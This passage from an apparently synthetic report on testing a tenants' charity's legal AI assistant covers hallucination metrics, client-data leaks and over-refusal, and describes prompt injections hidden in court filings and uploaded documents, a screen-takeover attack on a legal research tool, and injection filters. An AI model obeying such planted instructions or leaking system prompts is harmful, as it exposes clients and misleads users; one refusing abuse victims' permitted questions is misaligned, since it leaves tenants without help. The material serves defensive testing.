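| You can stay in your home until the tribunal decides | Tribunal guide | Yes |
| The challenge is free | Tribunal guide | No |
| You may bring a friend to the hearing | Tribunal guide | No |
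| You should keep a copy of the notice | Leaflet | No |

The reference answer contains five claims, two of which appear in the table. The other three come from the amended section: the limit is 14 days, it runs from the day the tenant receives the notice, and the tribunal accepts late challenges only in exceptional cases. The passages support all six claims in the system's answer, so faithfulness is 100 per cent. The system's answer contains two of the five reference claims, so correctness is 40 per cent.

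Neither percentage shows how much harm the answer could do. Correctness would still be 40 per cent if the three missing claims were trivial, and false additions don't lower it. If the assistant had given both limits, it would have scored a point for the 14 days and lost nothing for the 28. The lawyers therefore also compare every claim in the answer with current law. Here they would record a serious legal error because of the 28 days, whatever the two scores.

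Real systems show a similar gap. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduces ClaimRAG-LAW, a set of legal test questions used to measure both faithfulness and correctness (under the name "recall"). On its GDPR questions, a system that combined a search by meaning with the Mixtral model scored 91.9 per cent for faithfulness but 56.0 per cent for correctness. The passages it retrieved supported only about two-thirds of the reference claims, so even a perfect summary of them would have missed about a third. A system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 scored 90.9 per cent for faithfulness and 78.2 per cent for correctness. A buyer who compared only faithfulness would have slightly preferred the Mixtral system, even though it left out more of the law.

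Readers comparing studies need to check how each one defines its terms. Magesh and colleagues use "correctness" to mean the factual accuracy of a response, which is different from the share of reference claims the response contains.

### The test of Singapore's LawNet AI

The Singapore Academy of Law built LawNet AI to answer lawyers' research questions from cases and legislation, and Resaro tested it in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes LawNet AI as a single-turn application, which takes one question and gives one answer. Testing such a tool provides little evidence of how well a system handles conversations in which the user reveals an important fact only in a later message.

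Resaro and the academy chose to test three risks: incorrect, unfaithful or incomplete answers; leaks of confidential material such as the system prompt; and inconsistent answers to identical or reworded questions. These overlap with the risks in IMDA's voluntary guidelines, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which put hallucination and inaccuracy first among five risks. Resaro gave no scores in its public summary, but concluded that faithfulness, citations and completeness had to be tested together to judge whether lawyers could trust the answers.

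Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes a test of an unnamed legal research platform with the same three concerns. Tech Touch Asia's *Resaro, Partnership on AI further AI quality assurance discussion at ATxSummit* (2026) links the case to the Singapore scheme, so the platform is very probably LawNet. The system scored high on faithfulness but low on retrieval quality. It often failed to find the most relevant sources in its knowledge base, so its answers were not fabricated but could be incomplete or irrelevant. The answer in the invented tenant example fails in much the same way.

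The paper gives no figures for this case either, so a reader cannot tell what "low" means, how many questions Resaro asked, or whether the developer's repairs worked. Resaro tested the system and led the writing of the paper, and it has a commercial interest because it sells testing that uses the method the paper recommends. That method, the AI Solutions Quality Index, grades a system from A to E on about fifteen qualities. The case is weak evidence that this method is better than others. The diagnosis is more believable, because it is unfavourable to Resaro's client and resembles the results on ClaimRAG-LAW.

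According to LawNet's release note, IMDA's own model, GPT-Legal Q&A, powers the search. If Resaro tested a version with that model, IMDA both led the sandbox and supplied part of the product. Nothing suggests that this affected the test, but a formal report should declare such an interest.

### Commercial tools in 2024

When Magesh and colleagues ran their preregistered test, LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. The researchers put their 200-odd questions to three legal research tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, to GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a proposition.

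The three legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, and Westlaw's tool did so nearly twice as often as the other two. All three did better than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, meaning refusals or answers without proper support, to more than 60 per cent. A system that seldom answers has fewer chances to be wrong, so an error rate alone would have made that tool look better than it was.

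The vendors have had more than two years to change their products, so nobody should quote these rates as a description of what is on sale in 2026. The study's design is less dated, and ClaimRAG-LAW borrows its four categories of question: general research, factual recall, false premises, and questions that depend on a jurisdiction or date.

### Eight laboratory systems in 2026

Das and colleagues published a more detailed analysis in August 2026. It covers eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The first search method, BM25, finds passages that share words with the question, and the second, E5, finds passages with a similar meaning. Each system answered the 317 questions in ClaimRAG-LAW, 149 in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. An outside legal expert then wrote 142 more questions, half on each text, and six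 of the systems answered them.

Software split the answers into claims. A claim counted as a hallucination if neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported it. The claim-level rate is the average share of such claims, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one.

| System | Claims per answer, GDPR | Claim-level rate, GDPR | Answer-level rate, GDPR | Answer-level rate, civil code | Answer-level rate, expert's questions (GDPR / civil code) |
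|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% / 40.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 41.1% | Not tested |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% / 9.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% / 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% / 33.8% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 13.7% | Not tested |
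| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% / 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% / 25.4% |

BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest claim-level rate on the GDPR, at 1.5 per cent, but one in five of its answers still contained a hallucination because each answer made many claims. If each claim independently has a 1.5 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer with 18 claims has about a 24 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.985¹⁸). The observed figure was a little lower, probably because errors tend to occur together. Of the 30 answers with a hallucination, 15 had more than one.

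A low claim-level rate can therefore make a system that writes long answers look safer than it is. BM25 with Mixtral and E5 with GPT-4 each had at least twice the claim-level rate of BM25 with GPT-5, but the same answer-level rate, because their answers were shorter.

The charity's 2 per cent limit applies to whole answers, not single claims, because one wrong deadline is enough to lose a home. By the same arithmetic, an assistant that makes 18 claims per answer could stay below the limit only if fewer than about one claim in 900 contained a serious legal error, or about one in 300 if it made six claims per answer. Longer answers are also harder to review, since a solicitor with five minutes to check 18 claims has about 17 seconds for each. Asking the developer for shorter answers would help with both problems, although a short answer has less room to state exceptions.

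### Who asks, and who writes the questions

Das and colleagues also sorted the benchmark questions by whether a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen might ask them. They conclude that experts' questions generally led to fewer hallucinations, but their results are mixed. On the civil code, BM25 with Llama hallucinated in 26 per cent of its answers to experts' questions and 80 per cent of its answers to citizens' questions. Across the eight systems and two texts, however, citizens' questions had a lower hallucination rate than experts' questions in 12 of 16 comparisons.

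This does not mean that tenants will get better answers than lawyers will. GPT-4 generated the benchmark questions, and the citizens' questions are short, tidy requests for facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. None resembles a message a worried tenant would type on a phone. The charity's former tenants will provide a better test.

The expert's 142 questions also changed the results more than Das and colleagues suggest. They report that the main trends held, and the Llama systems did remain among the worst. But on the civil code, the answer-level rate for BM25 with GPT-5 rose from 8.3 to 33.8 per cent, level with one of the Llama systems. E5 with GPT-4 had the lowest rate on the expert's questions for both texts, so a deployer who had chosen the benchmark's best performer would not have had the best system for those questions.

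On the GDPR, the answer-level rate for BM25 with GPT-5 rose only slightly, from 20.1 to 22.5 per cent. Its claim-level rate rose from 1.5 to 7.2 per cent, while its answers shrank from about 18 claims to five. Testers who recorded only one rate would have misread what happened, so the charity records both.

The study has limits that matter for a deployer:

- GPT-5, the newest model, was about a year old when the paper appeared, and the others were older.
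- The researchers built all eight systems in a laboratory, with fixed settings, and did not test commercial products.
- Each system searched a single legal text, so no old leaflet or neighbouring country's statute could mislead it.
- Only three of the 317 questions depended on a jurisdiction or date, and the analysis by category leaves them out.
- Only 13 questions had a false premise, and BM25 with GPT-5's perfect score on them did not survive a larger set.
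- One legal expert validated the benchmark, and the grading software makes errors of its own, especially with contradictions.

The definition of a hallucination matters even more, because the invented assistant's 28-day claim would not count as one if the leaflet supports it. The paper also reports stricter rates, which should count only claims that the evidence contradicts. Several of these are higher than the ordinary rates, even though the ordinary rates should include the same claims, so it would be unwise to rely on them without an explanation. The study is good evidence that a system can often give bad answers even when few of its individual claims are hallucinated, but it cannot be used to predict the charity's failure rate.

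### Can another model check the citations?

A developer may propose a second model that checks every citation before the user sees the answer. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well language models do this, using 3,396 short claims created from 85 decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals. The claims were in the style of the explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. A quarter were accurate, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter added something that the decision did not contain. Seven models each received the full decision with one claim at a time and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found.

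The best model was right 97 per cent of the time. Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3 per cent of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4 per cent of the claims with no basis in the decision. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of those baseless claims. The hardest kind introduced a plausible precedent that the decision never cited, and the models labelled these claims correctly only 72 per cent of the time on average.

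Some of the errors came from using legal knowledge that was not in the source. One claim described a case as an appeal over leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision gave only the statute's number, but most models accepted the claim, apparently because they had learned in training what that statute covers. Many lawyers would accept it too. A deployer should decide before the test whether a true claim with an incomplete source counts as an error and, if so, how serious it is.

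Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims, but the gain is uncertain. At least four of the seven were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.7 per cent, so requiring a majority to agree on the right label would have been less accurate than using the best model alone. That model, a version of Gemini, had also helped to build the dataset, which may have given it an advantage. The claims are synthetic and come from one court. Every model could also read the whole decision, whereas a checker inside a legal assistant may see only a few passages.

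If the developer adds a citation checker, the charity's testers should concentrate on claims that go beyond the source, because a checker is more likely to miss those than outright contradictions. To test the solicitor's review, they can alter some of the assistant's correct answers in the ways Demir and Canbaz altered claims, and mix them with unaltered ones. Demir and Canbaz swapped one party for another, reversed outcomes, changed "if" to "regardless of", attributed a dissenting judge's view to the majority, and inserted plausible details that the decision lacked. If the solicitor catches the reversed outcomes but misses the inserted details, she is probably judging whether each answer sounds right without opening the sources, and the charity can change her instructions or allow her more time.

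## Testing confidentiality and resistance to hostile documents

Under the charity's invented scope, one confirmed disclosure of a client's material to another client blocks the pilot. A disclosure can happen through the language model or bypass it through the search index, a supplier's logs or an unprotected address on the web server, so the testers need a separate test for each route.

### One client's file in another client's answer

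A standard search ranks passages by how well they match the question, whoever is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition as a formula. When user *u* asks question *q*, a safe search returns only those documents *d* for which

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit

where θ is the lowest relevance score the search accepts and P is the access rule. To see what happens without the second condition, they divided 300 synthetic documents among three departments and sent 300 requests from accounts in one department for another's documents. Without the access rule, 98 to 100 per cent of the requests brought back at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. Arceo and Narsing were testing their own design on a small, tidy store, so a law firm should take the 98 per cent more seriously than the zero.

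The access rule has to apply before the model receives any text, because a passage that never reaches the model cannot appear in its answer. Labelling passages as off limits relies on the model to withhold them. *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal memory assistants, tried such labels with five fairly small models, which still disclosed the protected fact in 71 to 99 per cent of the cases where they should have declined. Larger models may do better.

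The charity's testers check for this kind of leak with the unique details they planted in the synthetic files:

1. They log in as the tenant who owns a file and ask a question that the planted detail answers. If the assistant cannot find the dog's name even for its owner, its failure to reveal the name to others proves nothing.
2. They ask the same question from an account without access, followed by vaguer questions that an innocent tenant might ask and direct requests of the kind a violent former partner would make.
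3. They repeat some of these questions late in a long conversation, and again after a second user has logged in on the same browser. Stored conversations can carry material forward without a fresh check of who may see it.
4. They search every answer for every planted detail, then check the logs for passages that the system retrieved but did not quote.
5. The security tester sends some requests straight to the server. If only the web page checks access rights, anyone who bypasses the page also bypasses the check.

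The first step also matters after a repair, because a crude access rule can make the search useless. In one of Arceo and Narsing's set-ups, the system searched everything and then discarded the forbidden results. The right passage was always among the top five when the store held 100 passages, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when it held 50,000, because other departments' documents had taken the top places. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the access rule during the search.

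A system can also disclose confidential information when the person asking is allowed to see the file. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that drafts replies to emails. A lawyer is allowed to see the client's whole file, but the opponent who receives the reply is not. If a firm's system drafts letters, the testers should ask for some addressed to outsiders and search them for planted details.

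### Access rights that the index has lost

Most organisations control who can open which file. Indexing the files copies their text into a new store, but the access rights may not carry over. Even if they do, they may go out of date when a caseworker moves to another team, a client withdraws consent, or a law firm sets up an information barrier between two groups of its lawyers whose clients are in dispute.

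Arceo and Narsing's perfect result does not cover these changes. They assumed that a document's owner never changes after indexing and that the login system always identifies the user correctly, and they used a simple stand-in for that system. Both assumptions need testing in a real organisation.

The charity's testers give a caseworker's account access to a marked file, confirm that the assistant uses it, and then withdraw the access in the original file store. They question the assistant again immediately, an hour later and after the next scheduled re-indexing. They do the same with a file they have deleted, and also look for its contents in saved conversations and automatic summaries. These tests measure how long the assistant can still use a file after access is withdrawn or the file is deleted. If it can do so until a nightly update, the charity has to decide whether it can tolerate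 a day's delay, which it probably can't when the file concerns a tenant hiding from a former partner.

### Logs, personal data and the system prompt

A tenant's question may leave copies with the model's provider, the company that hosts the search and a service that records software errors. Medeiros (2026), in *Your AI Brainstorm Just Waived Attorney-Client Privilege*, warns that the terms of consumer AI tools frequently let the supplier share what users type or train on it. This general commentary by a lawyer doesn't establish what any particular business contract allows, so the charity has to read its own contracts.

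The testers cannot look inside a supplier's systems, but they can check part of what the contracts promise. The security tester records every outside address the test copy sends data to during a day of testing, and compares the list with the suppliers the charity knows about. The testers also send a question containing a planted detail, ask each supplier to find it in its logs, and ask again after the date by which the supplier has promised to delete it. If a supplier cannot find the question before it is deleted, its later report that the question has gone is not credible. If the deletion date falls after the test ends, the report marks this item "not assessed".

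Personal data can also appear in answers even when the access controls work. Suppose a caseworker saved a letter as a template and left the tenant's name and telephone number in it. Every user is allowed to see the template, so the access controls don't prevent the leak. The testers ask ordinary questions that call for templates and examples, scan the answers for names, addresses and numbers, and check whether each one belongs to the person asking.

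The result depends on how leaks are counted. In *RAG-CT*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four published extraction methods on a system that searched real company emails, with 100 hostile questions for each method. Every question leaked at least one piece of personal data, so the four methods scored the same by that measure. But the number of personal details leaked ranged from 109 to 201 across the methods, and the number of different passages exposed ranged from 112 to 238. The charity records all three figures.

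A system prompt can leak as well, and Resaro included this risk in its test of LawNet AI. Testers can put a harmless marker phrase in the test copy's prompt and search the answers for it. They also need to look for paraphrases, since the model may not quote its instructions word for word. Mondaq's *Prompt Injection* calls system prompts "Crown Jewel" assets because they define what a tool refuses to do and how it cites sources. Relying on the prompt's secrecy seems a poor basis for security in a legal assistant. A developer should assume that somebody will eventually extract the prompt, so it is more important to check whether it contains a password, a client's name or the only access rule. If it contains none of them, the charity grades a leak as minor.

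### Documents from the other side

A legal AI system has to read documents written by people who want its user to lose, such as the landlord in the invented example, and any of those people could put a prompt injection in a document.

Prompts aimed at AI have already been hidden in court filings. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports that a Connecticut judge, reading a printed motion, noticed a passage in tiny white type that a self-represented litigant had addressed to any AI that might review the document. In August 2026 the judge ordered him to make all future filings on paper, although the court does not run AI on its filings. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that this is believed to be the first such attack on a US court. In Brazil, according to Mondaq, a labour court's AI system caught a similar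 passage in May 2026 before the model processed it, and the court fined the two lawyers responsible 10 per cent of the amount in dispute.

Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, points out that the person most likely to put such a document through AI is the solicitor on the other side. He also thinks the risk in disclosure (the exchange of documents before trial) is easy to overstate, because most of those documents date from before anyone expected a dispute. Letters, pleadings and witness statements written for the case deserve more suspicion, as does material from the public. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool for detecting hidden prompts and reports finding them in CVs, academic papers and student theses.

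A hostile document could harm the charity's tenants in three ways. It could make the assistant give a wrong answer, such as calling a defective notice valid. It could make a summary of the tenancy agreement leave out a clause, such as the landlord's duty to repair. It could also make the assistant send details from the tenant's file to an outside address, which is the most serious of the three when the assistant can send emails or open web pages. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that every AI agent they tested in simulated workplaces was substantially vulnerable to such manipulation.

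The testers prepare three versions of each landlord's letter: the original, one with a harmless extra paragraph, and one with a hostile instruction. They need the harmless version because a change in the answer might only show that the system reacts to any edit. The security tester writes the hostile instructions and keeps the wording in a restricted annex, since the report may circulate widely. The testers upload each version several times in new sessions and check that:

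- the legal conclusion is the same for all three versions
- a summary includes every clause that the lawyers marked as important beforehand
- the network records show no contact with unexpected addresses
- the text that the software extracts from the file matches what a person sees on the printed page
- the letter has no effect on answers to other tenants
- the solicitor gets a warning about suspicious text and can find it in the original

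It is easy to forget to check whether an uploaded letter affects other tenants' answers. If uploaded letters enter the shared part of the corpus, a single landlord could influence the advice given to every client.

### Two incidents at legal AI companies

Two disclosures in December 2025 showed how such weaknesses can arise in commercial legal products. The first concerned Vincent AI, a research assistant made by vLex. *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes how hidden text in an uploaded document could make Vincent repeat web code in its answer. The user's browser then ran the code as if it were part of vLex's own page. In the demonstration, the code covered the screen with a false login form that collected the user's password. It could also run again each time the user opened the saved conversation, and PromptArmor believed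 an attacker could also have reached client data. PromptArmor reported no takeover of vLex's servers and no leak between customers. vLex changed the product in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before publication.

The second involved Filevine, whose software many law firms use to manage cases. In *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), Alex Schapiro describes finding an address on a Filevine system that answered requests without a login. The reply contained an administrator's key to one law firm's entire online file store. He searched the store for "confidential", got nearly 100,000 results, stopped and told Filevine the same day, 27 October. He does not claim to have opened the files. Filevine confirmed the repair on 21 November. After talking to the company, Schapiro added that the incident affected a single firm and a non-production system (one not meant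 for live work).

The Filevine fault was only an ordinary web security flaw. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) notes that the problem was not in the AI agent and that a better language model would have made no difference. In the Vincent fault, hidden text did manipulate the model, but most of the danger came from a web page that ran the model's output as code instead of displaying it as plain text. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21832* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, records a similar flaw in another product, HCL AION, and rates it as medium severity.

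Two housing lawyers could question the charity's assistant for a month without finding either fault. Schapiro found his by reading the code that the web page loads, without asking the system a legal question, so the team includes a security tester. She lists every address that the assistant's page contacts and tries each one without logging in, then with an ordinary tenant's account. She also checks that the page displays any code in an answer as text instead of running it, and she looks for forgotten demonstration and test systems. The charity's own test copy is also a non-production system, so it needs proper access controls even though its client files are synthetic.

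PromptArmor advises vLex's customers to prohibit uploads from unverified sources on the internet. A tenants' charity could hardly extend that ban to landlords' letters, because those letters are often the reason a tenant asks for help. The charity has to accept hostile documents and limit what they can do.

### What the defences cost

The obvious defence is a filter that looks for suspicious instructions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven such filters on 683 real commercial contracts from a contract review service and 510 public ones, and planted attacks in 60 contracts from each set. The table shows some results for the service's contracts. The detection score measures how well a filter distinguishes an attacked contract from the original, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

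| Filter | Clean contracts flagged | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 0.68 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 0.90 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 0.70 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small version) | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model with instructions | 1.7% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, a larger general model with instructions | 0.0% | 1.00 |

DistilBERT and one other filter flagged every public contract. The small Prompt Guard flagged no clean contracts, but it also failed to recognise the attacks. Horizon Labs' filter did well on the attacks, but it also scored 0.83 on harmless additions, so it was probably detecting edits more than hostility. Contracts are full of commands to the parties, which may partly explain why the filters struggled.

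Testing a filter on short samples can overstate how well it works on full contracts. One of the older filters detected three of four blunt attacks when tested on them alone, but flagged only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained such attacks. The specialised filters also missed almost all false claims that lawyers had already settled a point, which can influence a review without giving any instruction. When Haiku screened each contract and Opus checked those Haiku flagged, together they caught 90 per cent of the attacks that the filters are meant to catch and raised no false alarms on clean contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

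Heimann and colleagues work for a company that sells contract review, and they measured whether attacks were detected, not whether an attack would have changed the review. Their contracts were American and much longer than a landlord's letter. The charity still has reason to follow their advice to alert a lawyer instead of blocking the document. They also warn that too many false alarms wear out the person who receives them. If each of the charity's 400 tenants uploaded one letter and a filter wrongly flagged 15 per cent of them, the solicitor would get about 60 false alarms.

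Privacy controls have similar drawbacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that they commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality. Lyu and colleagues' defence blocks questions that match one record far better than any other, on the assumption that someone is trying to extract that record. In their medical data, it cut the share of successful attacks to 8 per cent or less. But a tenant who asks about her own eviction notice is also looking for one record, so the filter could block her question too. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many legitimate questions it blocked.

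Filters on violence, sex and crime can do more direct harm. A tenant may ask whether she can change the locks because her former partner has threatened to kill her, or how to answer an accusation that her son sells drugs from the flat. If the assistant refuses to discuss these subjects, it can't help the people who most need the charity.

Telling the model that it works in a legal setting may not reduce needless refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions from a set designed to reveal such refusals, and found that they tended to refuse more when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel to a supreme court. It used small models because confidentiality rules can prevent lawyers from sending material to a commercial provider. An earlier version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), covered routine tasks such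 as summary and translation, and checked the results on Swiss court texts. A deployer who moves to a small in-house model to protect client confidentiality may therefore get more refusals, and should measure them before switching.

The charity needs realistic questions for this, and *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) is a good model. It collected 385 questions that abuse survivors had asked, chose 193 as representative, and had experts rate the answers. The charity's caseworkers and former tenants write similar questions about housing, each in two versions, one with the violent or criminal detail and one without. If the assistant answers only the version without the detail, the detail caused the refusal.

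The lawyers sort the responses into useful answers, correct referrals and wrongful refusals. An answer that gives only a helpline number counts as a wrongful refusal if the tenant also asked about her deadline. A wrongful refusal is a moderate fault if the assistant passes the question to the solicitor, because the tenant loses time. The lawyers record a serious legal error if it doesn't pass the question on, because she could miss her 14-day deadline.

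## How many tests are enough, and how to score them

The charity's testers search for failures by any means the scope allows, and they also estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. These jobs need different questions, because the estimate depends on questions like those the 400 tenants in the pilot will ask. A single percentage combining both sets of results would not accurately describe either set.

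### Searching for failures

A tester searching for faults changes each attempt based on the result of the last. For example, she might hide an instruction in a landlord's letter, find that the assistant ignores it, then move the instruction into a table and try again. If the fortieth version works, she has proved that the fault exists, and the charity can get it repaired. But this doesn't show that one in 40 real letters will mislead the assistant, because her test letters don't represent the letters landlords send.

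Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of result an "existence proof" and object to treating success rates from a search as measurements. One of their examples is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The first, given 392 tries at each request, had a reported success rate of 89 per cent, and the second, given one try, had a rate of 31 per cent. A jailbreak that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 plain requests to a model 50 times each, using no trick except a setting that made its answers more random, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once.

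A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risk is low, since the results depend on who is in the red team, their instructions and the number of attack rounds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that the number of attempts is little help, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out only one trial. If the charity's security tester sends 500 requests for other tenants' files and gets none, the charity cannot report this as no failures in 500 trials.

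The search's chance of finding an existing fault matters more. Kaur, who works for a security company's research lab, compares how likely faulty and sound systems are to produce a clean result. Suppose a search reports a fault in 90 per cent of faulty systems and, wrongly, in 10 per cent of sound ones. A sound system is then nine times as likely as a faulty one to produce a clean result (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If the search instead wrongly reports a fault in 85 per cent of sound systems, the ratio falls to 1.5 (0.15 ÷ 0.1). These figures are illustrative, and real ones are scarce. To estimate how often a search detects a fault, Kaur recommends trying it on a system known to have that fault.

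The charity can do a crude version of this. Someone outside the test team removes the access rule from a spare copy of the assistant, and the security tester examines both copies without knowing which is which. If she finds no leak in the faulty copy, her clean report on the other one is very little evidence that it doesn't leak.

### Sampling ordinary questions

To estimate how often the system fails in everyday use, the testers need a sample of questions that resembles the pilot. The solicitor has counted how often each topic appears in the live service's logs, and the lawyers write 300 questions in the same proportions, using wording supplied by the former tenants. In the invented logs, 4 per cent of questions are about the time limit for challenging an eviction notice, so 12 of the 300 test questions are too.

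This sample excludes the 40 deadline questions that produced six wrong answers, because the testers asked them after a caseworker had already seen the fault. The estimated failure rate for that topic is 15 per cent, with an upper bound of about 27 per cent. Only 4 per cent of tenants' questions are about deadlines, so this fault would add about 0.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

However, the overall rate can hide a high error rate on one topic. Among the 4,000 questions in the pilot, about 160 would concern the deadline, and about 24 of those answers would be wrong. A tenant who asks about the deadline would have about a one in seven chance of getting a wrong answer, so the charity reports the rate for this topic separately.

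Without a sample like this, even a perfect score is not firm evidence of how the system will perform in the pilot. Kaur points out that a system could almost always fail on questions that are common in use but almost absent from the test. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

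### What a clean result shows

Suppose each answer has a chance *p* of containing a serious legal error, and the testers ask *n* unrelated questions. The chance that every answer is free of serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system gives a seriously wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, testers who ask it 50 questions will see no failures about 60 per cent of the time ((0.99)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). That system would still make about 40 serious errors in the pilot's 4,000 answers. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the testers need 299 questions, or 2,995 if the system fails once in a thousand answers.

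The same formula gives the upper bound when the testers find nothing. They look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is known as the rule of three, which Kaur traces to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no failures in 300 questions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent (more precisely, 0.99). If the true rate were higher than 1 per cent, seeing no failures would have been unlikely. The bound does not mean that the true rate is 1 per cent, or that it has a 95 per cent chance of being lower.

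The bound shrinks as the number of questions grows but never reaches zero, so no finite test can demonstrate perfect accuracy. The administrative director of Alaska's courts said the AVA probate assistant needed to be "100% accurate" but added that this was really difficult with the technology, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

### Alaska's 16 questions

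The AVA team started with 91 test questions, but running them and having people review the answers took too long. According to NBC News, the team cut the list to 16, choosing some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that the team expected people to ask often. The Court Leader's Advantage page gives the number as 15, but the list it links to, Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has 16.

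If the questions had been a random sample of what users ask, a clean result on all 91 would have given an upper bound of about 3.2 per cent on the failure rate, and a clean result on 16 would have given about 17 per cent. The real lists were not random samples, so neither figure applies to AVA, but they show the most evidence the shorter list could provide. Two of its questions ask which bills and which creditors to pay first, and a system that gets one wrong will probably get the other wrong too.

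The short list of sixteen questions is still useful as a quick check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault, because it includes past mistakes. The wording also seems to have improved. The longer list from Court Leader opens with someone having died, and the shorter one with "My mom died and I don't know what to do", which is closer to what a bereaved person would type. A court with little money could keep a list like this for routine checks and pay for a proper sample once, before launch.

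### From 13 questions to 57

A perfect score on a small set can also mislead people who are choosing between systems. In the study by Das and colleagues, BM25 with GPT-5 failed none of the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions but failed 18 of the outside expert's 57 (about 32 per cent). The table gives results for all six systems that answered both sets, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

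| System | Failures on 13 benchmark questions | Failures on 57 expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 5 (38%) | 27 (47%) |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 4 (31%) | 9 (16%) |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 0 | 18 (32%) |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 8 (62%) | 25 (44%) |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3 (23%) | 5 (9%) |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 2 (15%) | 18 (32%) |

The sample size explains part of the change. With no failures in 13 questions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 21 per cent, so the perfect score was consistent with one wrong answer in five. But the 32 per cent failure rate is above that bound. If both sets had been equally hard for this system, there was only about a 1 per cent chance that all 18 failures would fall among the expert's questions. That figure understates the role of chance, because this system stands out as the best of eight on the benchmark, and the top scorer on 13 questions has probably been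 lucky.

The remaining difference suggests that the expert's questions were harder for this system, but both GPT-4 systems did better on them than on the benchmark questions. Together, the six systems failed on 28 per cent of the benchmark questions and 30 per cent of the expert's. A deployer therefore can't assume that a question set will be equally difficult for different models.

Any answer with at least one hallucinated claim counts as a failure here, so an answer that corrects the false premise can still fail because of an unsupported remark elsewhere. The figures therefore do not measure how often GPT-5 accepted a false premise.

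For the charity, 13 questions on a topic are enough to find a frequent fault but not to rule one out. The testers would need 59 questions without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate for false premises below 5 per cent.

### Repeated questions

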